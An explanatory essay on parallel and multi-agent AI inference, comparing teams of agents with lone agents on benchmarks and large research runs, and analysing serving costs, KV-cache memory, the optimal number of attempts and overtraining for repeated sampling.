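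A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for long, unbroken chains of thought that they wrote entirely themselves, and had never rewarded them for stopping partway to use a message from another agent. PaCoRe reports much the same behavior in a model thousands of times cheaper to run, which was given the right conclusions but started over anyway. To fix this, the researchers trained the model on problems where a solo attempt usually fails and the messages contain something useful.

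A model may also have good reason to work alone. Brown told Patel that parallel agents are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because no single agent has all the context. Early in training, before agents have learned to brief one another well, a team will often score lower than a lone agent, so rewarding only results would teach the model to stop delegating. Moonshot's early emphasis on parallel work and Avalon-M1's penalty for using too few agents both counter this. If the pressure is too strong, the model learns to start agents it does not need. Avalon-M1's training penalised any team that left part of its budget unused, although its teams of eight did worse than its teams of two on hard software bugs.

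Brown attributed OpenAI's later success mainly to more general and more powerful models, and he did not say what else had changed. OpenAI has not published whether or how it divides credit among its agents. Its products still leave customers part of the decision about when to start sub-agents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for software developers, explains how to instruct the main agent to start them either only when the user asks or whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality.

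## Faster results or new abilities: the evidence from large runs

A team of agents can outperform a single agent by reaching the same result sooner, or by reaching a result the single agent would never reach. A user who can wait does not need a team that only saves time.

To tell faster results from new abilities, an experimenter has to give one agent as many tokens as the whole team used, with no time limit. Suppose five agents solve a puzzle in about five hours, each writing a million tokens. One agent should then get five million tokens, which would take it about 26 hours to write at 54 tokens a second. If it solves the puzzle, the team was only faster, by most of a day. If it fails in run after run, the team can do something that one agent can't do, or can do only very rarely.

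Most published comparisons limit the lone agent, either by stopping it at the team's deadline or by replacing it with separate attempts, each of which can build only on its own share of the tokens. A lone agent also needs a good way to continue once its context is full. One common method is compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a summary. If the summaries leave out something important, the lone agent will look less able than it is.

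### Amdahl's law

If a team only saves time, Amdahl's law gives the most it can save. Let s be the share of the work that has to happen one step after another, and suppose that the rest divides perfectly among N agents. If one agent needs a total time of 1, the team needs s for the serial part and (1 − s)/N for the rest, so

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

The table applies this to a task that takes one agent 100 hours, 5% of it serial.

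| Agents | Serial part | Divided part | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 95 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 57 minutes | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 6 minutes | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 20, however many agents run, because the five serial hours, the critical path, would remain even if all other work took no time. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves 51 minutes. At s = 20%, the maximum speed-up is 5, and ten agents already reach 3.6.

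Real teams usually do worse than the formula predicts, because their members also spend time exchanging messages. The formula differs from the parallelisation exponent that economists use for human teams, which lets the speed-up grow without limit, though more and more slowly. Neither formula can describe a new ability, because both assume a task that one agent can finish.

### Speed and accuracy in Anthropic's tests

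Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares teams of agents with a single agent on two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a working copy from scratch. Anthropic used 166 of the 200 programs, leaving out those whose original version failed too many of the hidden tests. The team had three agents, one of them the lead. Each worked on its own copy of the code, and they exchanged messages and shared changes through Git.

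The team reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as the single agent, but used more tokens. It kept its lead until late in the run, when all the curves levelled off and met. This is what we would expect if the team saved time but added no ability. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.8 with three agents corresponds to a serial share of one third, which would cap the speed-up at 3 for any team size. This is a rough figure because it comes from one point on a curve and counts coordination overhead as serial work.

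Anthropic calculated the times by dividing each agent's tokens by fixed reading and writing speeds, then adding the measured time of its tool calls. This kept a busy server from distorting the comparison.

The other benchmark, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic tried a team of five equal agents, again with one as lead, and an orchestrator that did no searching itself but started sub-agents and waited for all of them to return. R&D World (2026) lists the corresponding scores for the stronger model Claude Mythos 5.

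| Model and arrangement | Accuracy | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one agent | 84.3% | 10 million |
| Opus 4.8, team of five | 85.4% | 5 million in total |
| Opus 4.8, orchestrator and sub-agents | 88.5% | none for the orchestrator |
| Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | |
| Mythos 5, multi-agent | 93.3% | |

The comparison with the team of five is close to the right experiment, because the single agent had twice the token limit and could take as long as it needed. The team took 20% as long and answered about 14 more questions correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

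The speed-up varied widely between questions, so an average fivefold speed-up from five agents would not show that the work divided perfectly. The team was no faster than one agent on questions that earlier Claude models always got right, while the median speed-up was about 3 on questions those models got right less than half the time. The few questions that took a lone agent longest dominate the average, and the team helped most on those.

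The orchestrator's lead of 4.2 points is too large to be due to chance, but the single agent may have been at a disadvantage here. It was limited to 10 million tokens, while the orchestrator had no limit, and its accuracy generally rose with its token limit. Some of the lead might therefore disappear if the single agent had no limit either. Mythos 5 gained even more from multiple agents, which cut its error rate from 12.0% to 6.7%, a reduction of 44% compared with 27% for Opus 4.8. These two models do not follow the trend Kim and colleagues found, in which coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger.

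Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) extends the comparison to 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents over time. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more helped much less. The group of 100 was ahead after two hours but later lost its lead.

Amdahl's law produces the same pattern without any difference in ability. If a task needs 30 hours from one agent and 5% of it is serial, a group of 100 finishes in 1 hour 47 minutes, a group of 30 in 2 hours 27 minutes and a group of ten in 4 hours 21 minutes. At a two-hour deadline, only the group of 100 has finished, but by the next morning all three have. The lone agent is still working then, so a chart that ends after a few hours would show a large gap between one agent and ten even if the lone agent would eventually finish too. The agents beyond the tenth mostly saved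 time, but it remains open what the first nine additional agents contributed.

### Thousands of separate jobs

Some work can be done almost entirely in parallel. For the mouse-brain study in October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research applied GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, to data on about 8 million cells in which scientists had disrupted individual genes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* that the study used nearly 2,000 agents. Each agent searched the literature to explain the effects of one genetic change, and the researchers then combined the reports.

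Experts also compared the reports with those of a single agent, without knowing which was which, and judged how new, well supported and worth following up the explanations seemed. Across 20 pairs, they preferred the distributed agents' report in 75% of the reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest a tie, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). Nobody has yet tested the explanations in the laboratory.

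This result is weak evidence about running agents at the same time, because the single agent had to analyse everything in one go. A fairer comparison would be a single agent that takes one genetic change at a time and clears its context before the next. It would do the same 2,000 jobs with the same model, so its reports should be about as good. No agent worked for longer than the 32 minutes the whole analysis took, so one agent would need at most 44 days for all 2,000 jobs. Dividing the work probably improved the reports, while running the parts in parallel cut the time from up to 44 days to half an hour. The often repeated claim that human scientists would need months to a year is PerturbAI's own estimate, not a measurement.

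Agents can divide the search for security flaws in software almost as well. Anthropic had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents coordinated on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run. It found more than agents working separately did, but Anthropic had directed the separate agents to a limited set of places in the code. Park and colleagues point out that where both methods searched the same places, Claude Mythos Preview used about as many tokens per flaw with either one. The group found more because it searched more widely and used more tokens, and a larger number of separate agents could have done the same.

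### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. They constructed a flow that starts at rest and, driven by a smooth force, forms an ever narrower, faster vortex while its total energy stays finite.

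OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run that used an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It completed the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time the agents had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

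The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of the work happened between messages. Wang and colleagues found that teams of ten did better than one team of 100. The group here was far larger than ten, though the two settings differ in almost every respect.

People also steered the search. OpenAI had given an easier problem, the same question for fluids without viscosity, to nearly 100 agents, which solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from. Later it used its coding agent Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. It also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

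The easier problem was a serial step that more agents could not remove. The 88 hours began with the first agents and the easier proof took about 50 hours, so the agents that built on it had at most 38 hours. The easier proof is also the only indication of what a small group of this model's agents can do. The smaller group used around 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for the whole 88 hours would use 880,000.

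Although nobody had solved the problem before, it may not have needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI made no comparison run with a single agent or with 1,000. Noam Brown, who doubts that so many were necessary, told Patel that he had no evidence for it and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He said OpenAI hadn't checked because of the cost. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* estimates that the run probably cost millions of dollars.

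Running the full experiment with one agent is impractical. At 54 tokens a second, one agent would need about 76 years to write 130 billion tokens, and even at 750 tokens a second it would need five and a half years. A group of 1,000 agents, each writing 54 tokens a second, could finish in 28 days.

Brown gives the model most of the credit, saying he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". Understanding AI suggests that he may mean a single instance would have found the proof eventually. The percentage is hard to interpret because the result depended on both the model and the number of agents. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and the strong model on its own could have taken decades. Brown's view is most plausible as a statement about what changed, since many groups ran large numbers of agents in 2025 and 2026, but this model was new. The number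 of agents still mattered a great deal for getting the proof by September 2026.

### One agent with five times the budget

The best evidence for new abilities comes from a paper by Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, published on 17 September 2026. On two ARC-AGI-3 games, they compared a team of five agents with five separate agents and with one agent that had five times the usual budget. The budget counts actions, meaning moves that change the state of the game, but not thinking.

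On LP85, 65% of the teams finished the game, but none of the separate agents got past the early levels. The success rate of the agent with the large budget never rose above 10%. On SB26, 15% of the teams finished, compared with about 8% for the best of five separate agents and none for the agent with the large budget. The 15% is three runs out of 20, so the lead over separate agents on SB26 could easily be chance, unlike the lead on LP85.

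The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which teams of five agents shared the budget of one. These teams did worse than the single agent. None got past the first level on LP85 or the third on SB26, because each member had too few moves to work out the rules.

This experiment comes close to separating speed from ability. However, the lone agent had a limit on its actions, though a generous one, and it was matched with the team on actions instead of tokens. Park and colleagues also chose the two games because communication helped there. Newer models do well on this benchmark without a team, so five communicating copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up for only some of the difference between an older model and a newer one.

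### Why a lone agent might never finish

Park and colleagues explain the advantage of teams with a staged task like the six-stage example above, but measured in time. The task has m stages, and X_ij is the time agent i would need for stage j. The best of several separate agents finishes after the smallest of their totals. A team that shares each confirmed step finishes after the total of the smallest times:

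T_best = min over i of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + … + (min over i of X_im)

If agent A needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and agent B needs 8 and 2, each needs 10 hours alone. Together they need 3 hours, because A solves the first stage and B the second.

The team gets faster even though the stages come strictly one after another, because adding searchers shortens a stage that is a search. The limit in Amdahl's law applies to steps that take a fixed time, such as a compilation.

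In their worked case, every search has the same chance of success at each moment, however long it has lasted. A team of k agents therefore takes 1/k as long as one agent on average. Separate agents fall further behind the team with each additional stage. With 20 stages, five agents and a deadline at half the average time one agent needs, the team is nearly certain to finish, while the chance that at least one of five separate agents finishes is about 2%.

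In this model, however, one agent searching for five hours has exactly the same chance of success as a team of five searching for one hour. The model explains why teams beat separate attempts, but a team in it can do nothing that a single agent couldn't do with more time.

Parallel agents can outperform a lone agent with the same total running time only if the lone agent makes less progress in its later hours than in its early ones. This happens if it settles on a wrong idea and stops looking for others, in which case four new agents help more than four more days. If every search instead needs a fixed minimum of reading and setup, the lone agent is more efficient because it does that work only once. LP85 looks like a case of getting stuck. A lone agent might also get unstuck if it occasionally deleted its history and continued from the last level it had cleared. Restarting helped the agents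 of Tan and colleagues get unstuck on optimisation tasks.

Teams can also get stuck. Park and colleagues describe herding, in which five agents pursue only two different ideas and so search about as fast as two agents. To prevent this, they instructed each agent to announce a distinct approach at the start and to keep one variation of its own when it copied another agent's solution.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

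Two further tasks lasted from hours to days and let the agents check their score at any time. In one, an agent writes a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. The best published result was 0.894.

| Time limit and model | Best lone agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
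| 72 hours, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |
| 72 hours, Opus 4.6 | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |

Lone agents gained little from more time. Giving Sonnet 4.6 24 times as long raised its best score by less than a point. The best team of three used nine agent-hours, and none of the twelve lone agents matched its score with 72 hours each. However, the table shows only the best runs, which depend heavily on luck. The two Sonnet teams that worked for up to 72 hours scored below the best three-hour team, probably because there were only two of them rather than 20.

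In the best run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and the score hardly moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score past 0.90. A third agent then counted contact with the walls of the box as well. The strongest lone agent also tried placing pieces by contact but gained less from it in three hours, so a single agent could find the idea, and the team's contribution was to develop it further.

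The other task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 96 hours. The best human solution took 2,461 bytes. The best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes, and a team of four reached 1,957. The team was behind during the first hour, but passed the human result after about 20 hours and two million output tokens. It also led at equal token counts, so its advantage didn't come only from producing more tokens.

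The team's final program combined two lines of work. One agent had a 1,993-byte design, which was larger than the team's shared best of 1,970 bytes. The agent added another agent's smaller scoring layer and got the design down to 1,959 bytes, and reordering the data saved the last two. A system that keeps only the best attempt would have discarded the 1,993-byte design. The final program's accuracy was 99.41% on the 10,000 test images, only one error fewer than the limit allows. The agents also submitted many versions to the same hidden test, so some may have passed by luck.

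In both tasks, separate agents levelled off while the team continued to improve, which is the pattern a new ability would produce. The classifier experiment compared the team with four separate agents, not with one agent that had 384 hours. The packing experiment is stronger evidence because it gave lone agents far more time than the winning team used.

Short tasks without a running score show no such gap. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) tested a team with three roles on 134 household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld. With equal numbers of model calls, the team completed about two more tasks than a single agent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times the compute, both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

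## What parallel instances cost and how many to run

Customers usually pay by the token, so ten attempts cost them about ten times as much as one. The company serving the model pays for chips and electricity, and the tenth attempt may cost it far less than the first or almost as much, depending on how long the attempts are and how many other users the chips are serving.

### Batches and stored attention state

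Because a chip reads the model's weights only once per step for a whole batch, extra instances take little additional time until calculation becomes the bottleneck. Galanti and colleagues derive the batch size at which that happens. Let M be the number of weights (at two bytes each), β the number of bytes the chip reads per second, F the number of calculations it does per second, and B the number of instances in the batch. Each instance needs about two calculations per weight, so one step for the whole batch takes the longer of two times:

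reading time = 2M/β

calculating time = 2BM/F

The time spent reading the model's weights from memory equals the time spent on calculations at B = F/β, whatever the size of the model. Based on Nvidia's published figures, this happens at 153 instances for its A100 chip, 295 for the H100 and 290 for the B200. B counts all instances on the chip, including those started by other users. If an H100 is already serving 50 users, each of them can run only about six attempts before the calculations become the bottleneck.

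The formula leaves out the stored attention state, or KV cache. For each token it processes, a model computes a set of numbers that it reuses for every later token in the same text. The server keeps these numbers in memory separately for each instance, and they take more space with every token. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB for the state of a 32,000-token text, or about 0.25 MB per token. Its weights take 64 GB at two bytes per weight. A chip with 192 GB of memory would therefore hold the weights and only 16 chains of 32,000 tokens, far fewer than 290 instances.

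N attempts at the same problem can share the part of this state that covers the prompt. A token's state depends only on the text before it, so this part is identical in every attempt and the server can keep one copy. N answers of L tokens to a prompt of P tokens then need memory for P + N·L tokens instead of N·(P + L). The table shows the difference for 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B.

| Prompt | Each answer | Separate copies of the prompt | One shared copy |
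|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 42 GB | 40 GB |
| 20,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 120 GB | 45 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 404 GB | 29 GB |

Sharing the computation for a common prompt saves almost nothing when instances work through a short maths question with a long chain of thought, but it saves a great deal when many instances answer briefly about a long document. Agents in a team benefit less, because their contexts diverge as soon as they open different files.

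Storing a shared prompt lowers the input price of parallel attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), storing a prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, and reading it again costs a tenth of that rate. At the launch prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, input for ten attempts at a 20,000-token prompt costs $1.00 without storage and about $0.22 with it. If each attempt writes 10,000 tokens, output adds $3.00 either way, so storage lowers the total by about a fifth, from $4.00 to about $3.22.

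### Speed for one user or output for all

At each step, when every instance writes one token, the chip reads the weights once for all instances but must read each instance's whole stored state separately. Suppose a chip reads 8 TB per second and runs Qwen3-32B for users whose chains have reached 16,000 of 32,000 tokens. Reading the weights then takes 8 milliseconds per step, and reading each instance's 4 GB of state adds half a millisecond.

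| Instances in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 ms | 118 | 118 |
| 4 | 10 ms | 100 | 400 |
| 16 | 16 ms | 63 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 24 ms | 42 | 1,333 |

A larger batch lowers the cost per token but slows each user's answer. This chip could never generate more than 2,000 tokens per second in total, because every token needs its own half millisecond. On a busy server, an additional attempt takes a place in the batch that another customer would have paid for, so it costs the company money even if it barely delays the user who requested it.

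Companies charge different prices for different speeds. GPT-5.5 has a fast mode that generates tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the price, as Brave New Coin reports. In the table, going from 32 instances to 16 also makes each user 1.5 times as fast, but each token costs only 1.33 times as much. OpenAI's higher markup may pay for capacity it keeps in reserve, or it may just be what customers in a hurry will pay. Future AGI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists batch processing, the slower option, at half the normal price in October 2026. Batch processing suits independent attempts because none of them waits for another, but agents that need one another's messages every few minutes can't use it in practice.

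### When another instance is worth its price

An instance is worth adding while the expected gain from it is larger than its price. Let V be the value of a solved task, c the price of one attempt and C(N) the coverage of N attempts. With a checker that recognises every correct attempt, the Nth attempt is worth running if

V · (C(N) − C(N − 1)) > c

Without such a checker, the rule uses accuracy after selection instead of C(N), and the gains run out at a smaller N. The saturation formula for separate attempts gave a stopping point for any chosen minimum gain ε, and this rule sets ε = c/V.

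The invented benchmark from earlier had four kinds of problem, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Suppose each attempt uses 10,000 output tokens at $20 per million, so it costs $0.20, and a solved problem is worth $50.

| Attempts | Coverage | Expected value | Price | Net value | Gain from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | $1.39 | $0.20 | $1.19 | $1.39 |
| 10 | 18.9% | $9.47 | $2.00 | $7.47 | $0.61 |
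| 26 | 29.8% | $14.92 | $5.20 | $9.72 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 43.5% | $21.74 | $20.00 | $1.74 | $0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | $34.09 | $200.00 | −$165.91 | under $0.01 |

The best number of attempts is 26. Running 100 attempts is still worth more to the user than it costs, but the last 74 cost $14.80 and add only $6.82 in value.

Coverage on this benchmark rises by roughly the same amount g, about 24.5 points, with each tenfold increase in attempts. The gain from the Nth attempt is then about g/(2.3·N), and the best number of attempts is about

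N* ≈ g·V / (2.3·c)

which is 27 here, close to the exact answer. If the solved task were worth $5,000, the best number would be about 2,500. Multiplying both sides by c shows that the best total spend is about a tenth of V, whatever an attempt costs. On a curve like this one, cheaper tokens lead a sensible user to run more instances and pay the same bill.

A user who can wait does better by running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success. Another attempt is worth paying for as long as its chance of success, given that all the earlier ones failed, exceeds c/V. On the invented benchmark, the chance stays above this threshold, 0.4%, until 35 attempts have failed. Running attempts one at a time raises the net value from $9.72 to $10.93 per task, but it takes up to an hour and 48 minutes at 54 tokens a second, compared with three minutes for 26 attempts in parallel.

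### Stopping early

Voting has no checker to confirm that an attempt is correct, but agreement among the attempts can show when to stop. Adaptive self-consistency (2023) samples one attempt at a time and stops once the leading answer is clear enough. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a plain vote among 64 attempts on three mathematics competitions. With four sizes of Qwen3 model, it used 28% to 67% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. But its critical path was 11 to 21 times as long, so it lost the main advantage of running attempts in parallel, which is speed.

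One method runs all 64 threads at once and checks them together. Every 500 tokens, it inserts a marker that ends the thinking and makes each thread give its current answer, then lets the thread continue from where it was. If the most common answer stays the same for several checks in a row, the method stops all threads. It also stops any single thread that disagrees with the majority for several checks in a row. Neither rule applies during an initial warm-up period, because early majorities are often wrong. The method relies on the winning answer usually emerging early. On average, the answer that finally won the vote first took the lead when the threads had reached only 31% of the length of the longest one.

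The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three competitions.

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 64 attempts | 68.6% | 1,101,000 | 31,900 |
| One attempt at a time until the vote is clear | 68.6% | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| Eight attempts at a time until the vote is clear | 68.6% | 772,000 | 134,000 |
| Each thread stops when its own answer settles | 63.2% | 890,000 | 27,400 |
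| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 825,000 | 21,600 |

Across the four models, Parallel-Probe cut total tokens by 22% to 26% and the critical path by 31% to 36%. Accuracy barely changed except with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it fell from 47.0% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues replayed each rule on stored attempts instead of running it live, so they measured tokens, not running time. The rule that stops threads that disagree with the majority suits only voting, where a minority answer would lose anyway. When a test suite or proof checker picks the answer, one of those threads may hold the only correct attempt.

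A system can also choose N before it starts. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, first measured how much a single N for a whole benchmark wastes. They found the smallest N, up to 128, that gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark, and then the smallest N that gave the highest expected accuracy on each problem. A problem's budget utilisation is its own smallest N divided by the benchmark's. In 79 of 84 combinations of model, benchmark and selection method, the average utilisation was below 1, and in 78 of them it was 0.5 or lower. Most problems are either so easy that a few attempts are enough or so hard that no number helps. A minority that improves steadily up to high N determines the N used for the whole benchmark. The five combinations with an average utilisation of 1 or more all used a trained scoring model, which sometimes did best on a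 benchmark at a small N.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the right N for a problem. The network's input is the model's internal state after it processes the problem, which carries some information about how hard the problem is for that model. With Qwen3-4B and a majority vote, this cut the running time by 21% to 60%, depending on the benchmark, and accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. Adaptive self-consistency saved memory in the same tests but took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as running every attempt at once.

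Running the attempts in sequence was slower because, on the hardware tested, a request for 128 attempts took only two to three times as long as a request for one. This holds when the chip has no other work, so someone running a model on their own machine can save time by running attempts together. A customer who pays by the token, or a company whose batches are always full, gains more from a rule that saves tokens, even if the attempts have to run in sequence.

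### Many cheap instances or one strong one

Suppose a strong model solves a problem with probability p and a cheap one with probability q. The cheap model needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

attempts to match a single attempt by the strong one, given a reliable checker. If the strong model succeeds half the time, this comes to four attempts at q = 20%, 14 at q = 5% and 69 at q = 1%. At launch, GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both write answers of the same length, Luna is the cheaper way to reach 50% only on problems it solves more than 13% of the time. Cheap models thus tend to win on problems that are fairly easy for them and lose badly on hard ones. The dollar comparison by Yang and colleagues fits this pattern, since one attempt by DeepSeek's cheap Flash model was enough in programming, while three judged attempts still fell short of Opus 5.5 in mathematics.

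Prices reflect business decisions as well as costs, so researchers have also compared the hardware work directly. Earlier studies counted only calculations, and on that measure small models with many attempts or long chains looked very efficient. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues also counted the work of reading the stored state, which shrinks much more slowly than the model. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but for 32,000 tokens it needs 8 GB of state, compared with 3.5 GB for the smaller model. Qwen3-0.6B's state is nearly three times the size of its 1.2 GB of weights. Once chains pass about 4,000 tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much work as the calculations with the weights, so a small model loses most of its advantage.

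One study compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. When it counted only calculations, every size was the best choice at some budget. When it also counted memory, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at budgets that gave less than 40% accuracy, and the smallest model was best only where accuracy was close to zero. The study recommends moving up to about 14 billion parameters before using more attempts or longer reasoning chains. In a second family of models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion. Choosing models this way cut the resources needed for a given accuracy to as little as a third. The exact threshold will vary, because the results for multiple attempts assume a perfect checker that finds a correct answer whenever there is one, and resource use was estimated with a formula based on the specifications of Nvidia's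 B200.

Eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model beat one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model in both speed and energy, which seems to contradict this. But the programs in that experiment were short and came without long reasoning, so the weights accounted for most of the time and energy, and a smaller model needed much less of both. Reasoning models write chains of tens of thousands of tokens, and most of their time and energy goes to stored state. Sadhukhan and colleagues propose reducing this with sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only part of the earlier text. A simple version ran 11 to 26 times faster on Nvidia's H200. If such designs spread, small models with many attempts will look better again.

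Even with short answers, the advantage depends on how busy the chip is. Galanti and colleagues estimate that a small model stays at least as fast as a large one up to

(size ratio) × (break-even batch) / (users served at once)

attempts per user. For 7 and 32 billion parameters on a B200, this gives about 1,300 attempts with one user and 13 with 100 users. Their measurements were less favourable than the formula. Eight attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model took longer than one by the 32-billion-parameter model on BigCodeBench. The saving in memory was more dependable. The 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts used 21.6 GB at its peak, compared with 73.0 GB for the large model, which can decide whether a model fits on a personal computer at all.

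A system can also use both kinds of model. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. The grade was the share of a large hidden set of database queries that the new program answered correctly.

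Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours they scored between 73% and 85%, and all eventually reached 100%. Costs ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers generated at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most.

| Combination | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
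| GPT-5.5 plans, GPT-5.5 works | about $1,190 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works | about $930 | $411 | $1,339 |

Nearly all of the saving came from the workers. Lin thinks this is because only a few moments in a large task need a very capable model, mainly the first division of the work and the major design decisions. A planner with a higher price per token did not help further. Claude Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it wrote so much less that it was slightly cheaper as a planner. However, its workers used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run substantially more expensive. Perhaps its shorter plans left the workers more to figure out.

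The experiment is weaker evidence on whether many agents are needed, because Cursor graded its single-agent runs of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only informally. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the cheap worker model. All four combinations eventually passed every test, so the grade cannot show differences in code quality. The comparison with Cursor's older agent system does show how much a badly organised team can waste. With Grok 4.5, the older system had more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

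### Training a model for repeated sampling

Developers who know that users will sample a model many times can train it differently. The usual rule for dividing a training budget, named after DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. It minimises the error of a single attempt. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add the cost of repeated attempts. For a model with M parameters, D training tokens and k attempts per question, the approximate numbers of calculations are

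training = 6·M·D

inference, per token of answer length = 2·M·k

With fixed training and inference budgets, a model half the size can have twice the training tokens and twice the attempts. The Chinchilla formula for the error is E + A/M^α + B/D^β, where M is the size of the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Roberts and colleagues add a term G/k^γ, where k is the number of attempts. With an inference budget of C_inf, k equals C_inf/(2M), so the new term becomes G·(2M/C_inf)^γ and grows with the size of the model. This shifts the best choice towards a smaller model trained on more tokens, which researchers call overtraining.

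They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they overtrained themselves. The table compares the best overtrained model with the best model under the usual rule, at the same training and inference budgets. The percentages are coverage, and the inference budget determines the number of attempts.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model under the usual rule |
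|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 attempts) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million, 12 attempts) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 attempt) |

The overtrained models did better than the usual ones on all eight tasks. The 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, while the 455-million-parameter one was trained on about 21 per parameter. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on example answers but could shrink. After one form of fine-tuning, the overtrained model scored 66.8% on the science questions of SciQ and the usual one scored 57.6%.

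These models are tiny and the tasks simple, and coverage assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer. The inference formula also counts only calculations with the weights. Sadhukhan and colleagues criticised other studies for the same omission, which made small models look too good. The best model for long chains of thought is therefore probably larger than the formula predicts. Developers already overtrain because small models are cheaper to serve. Google, for example, trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, about 860 per parameter.

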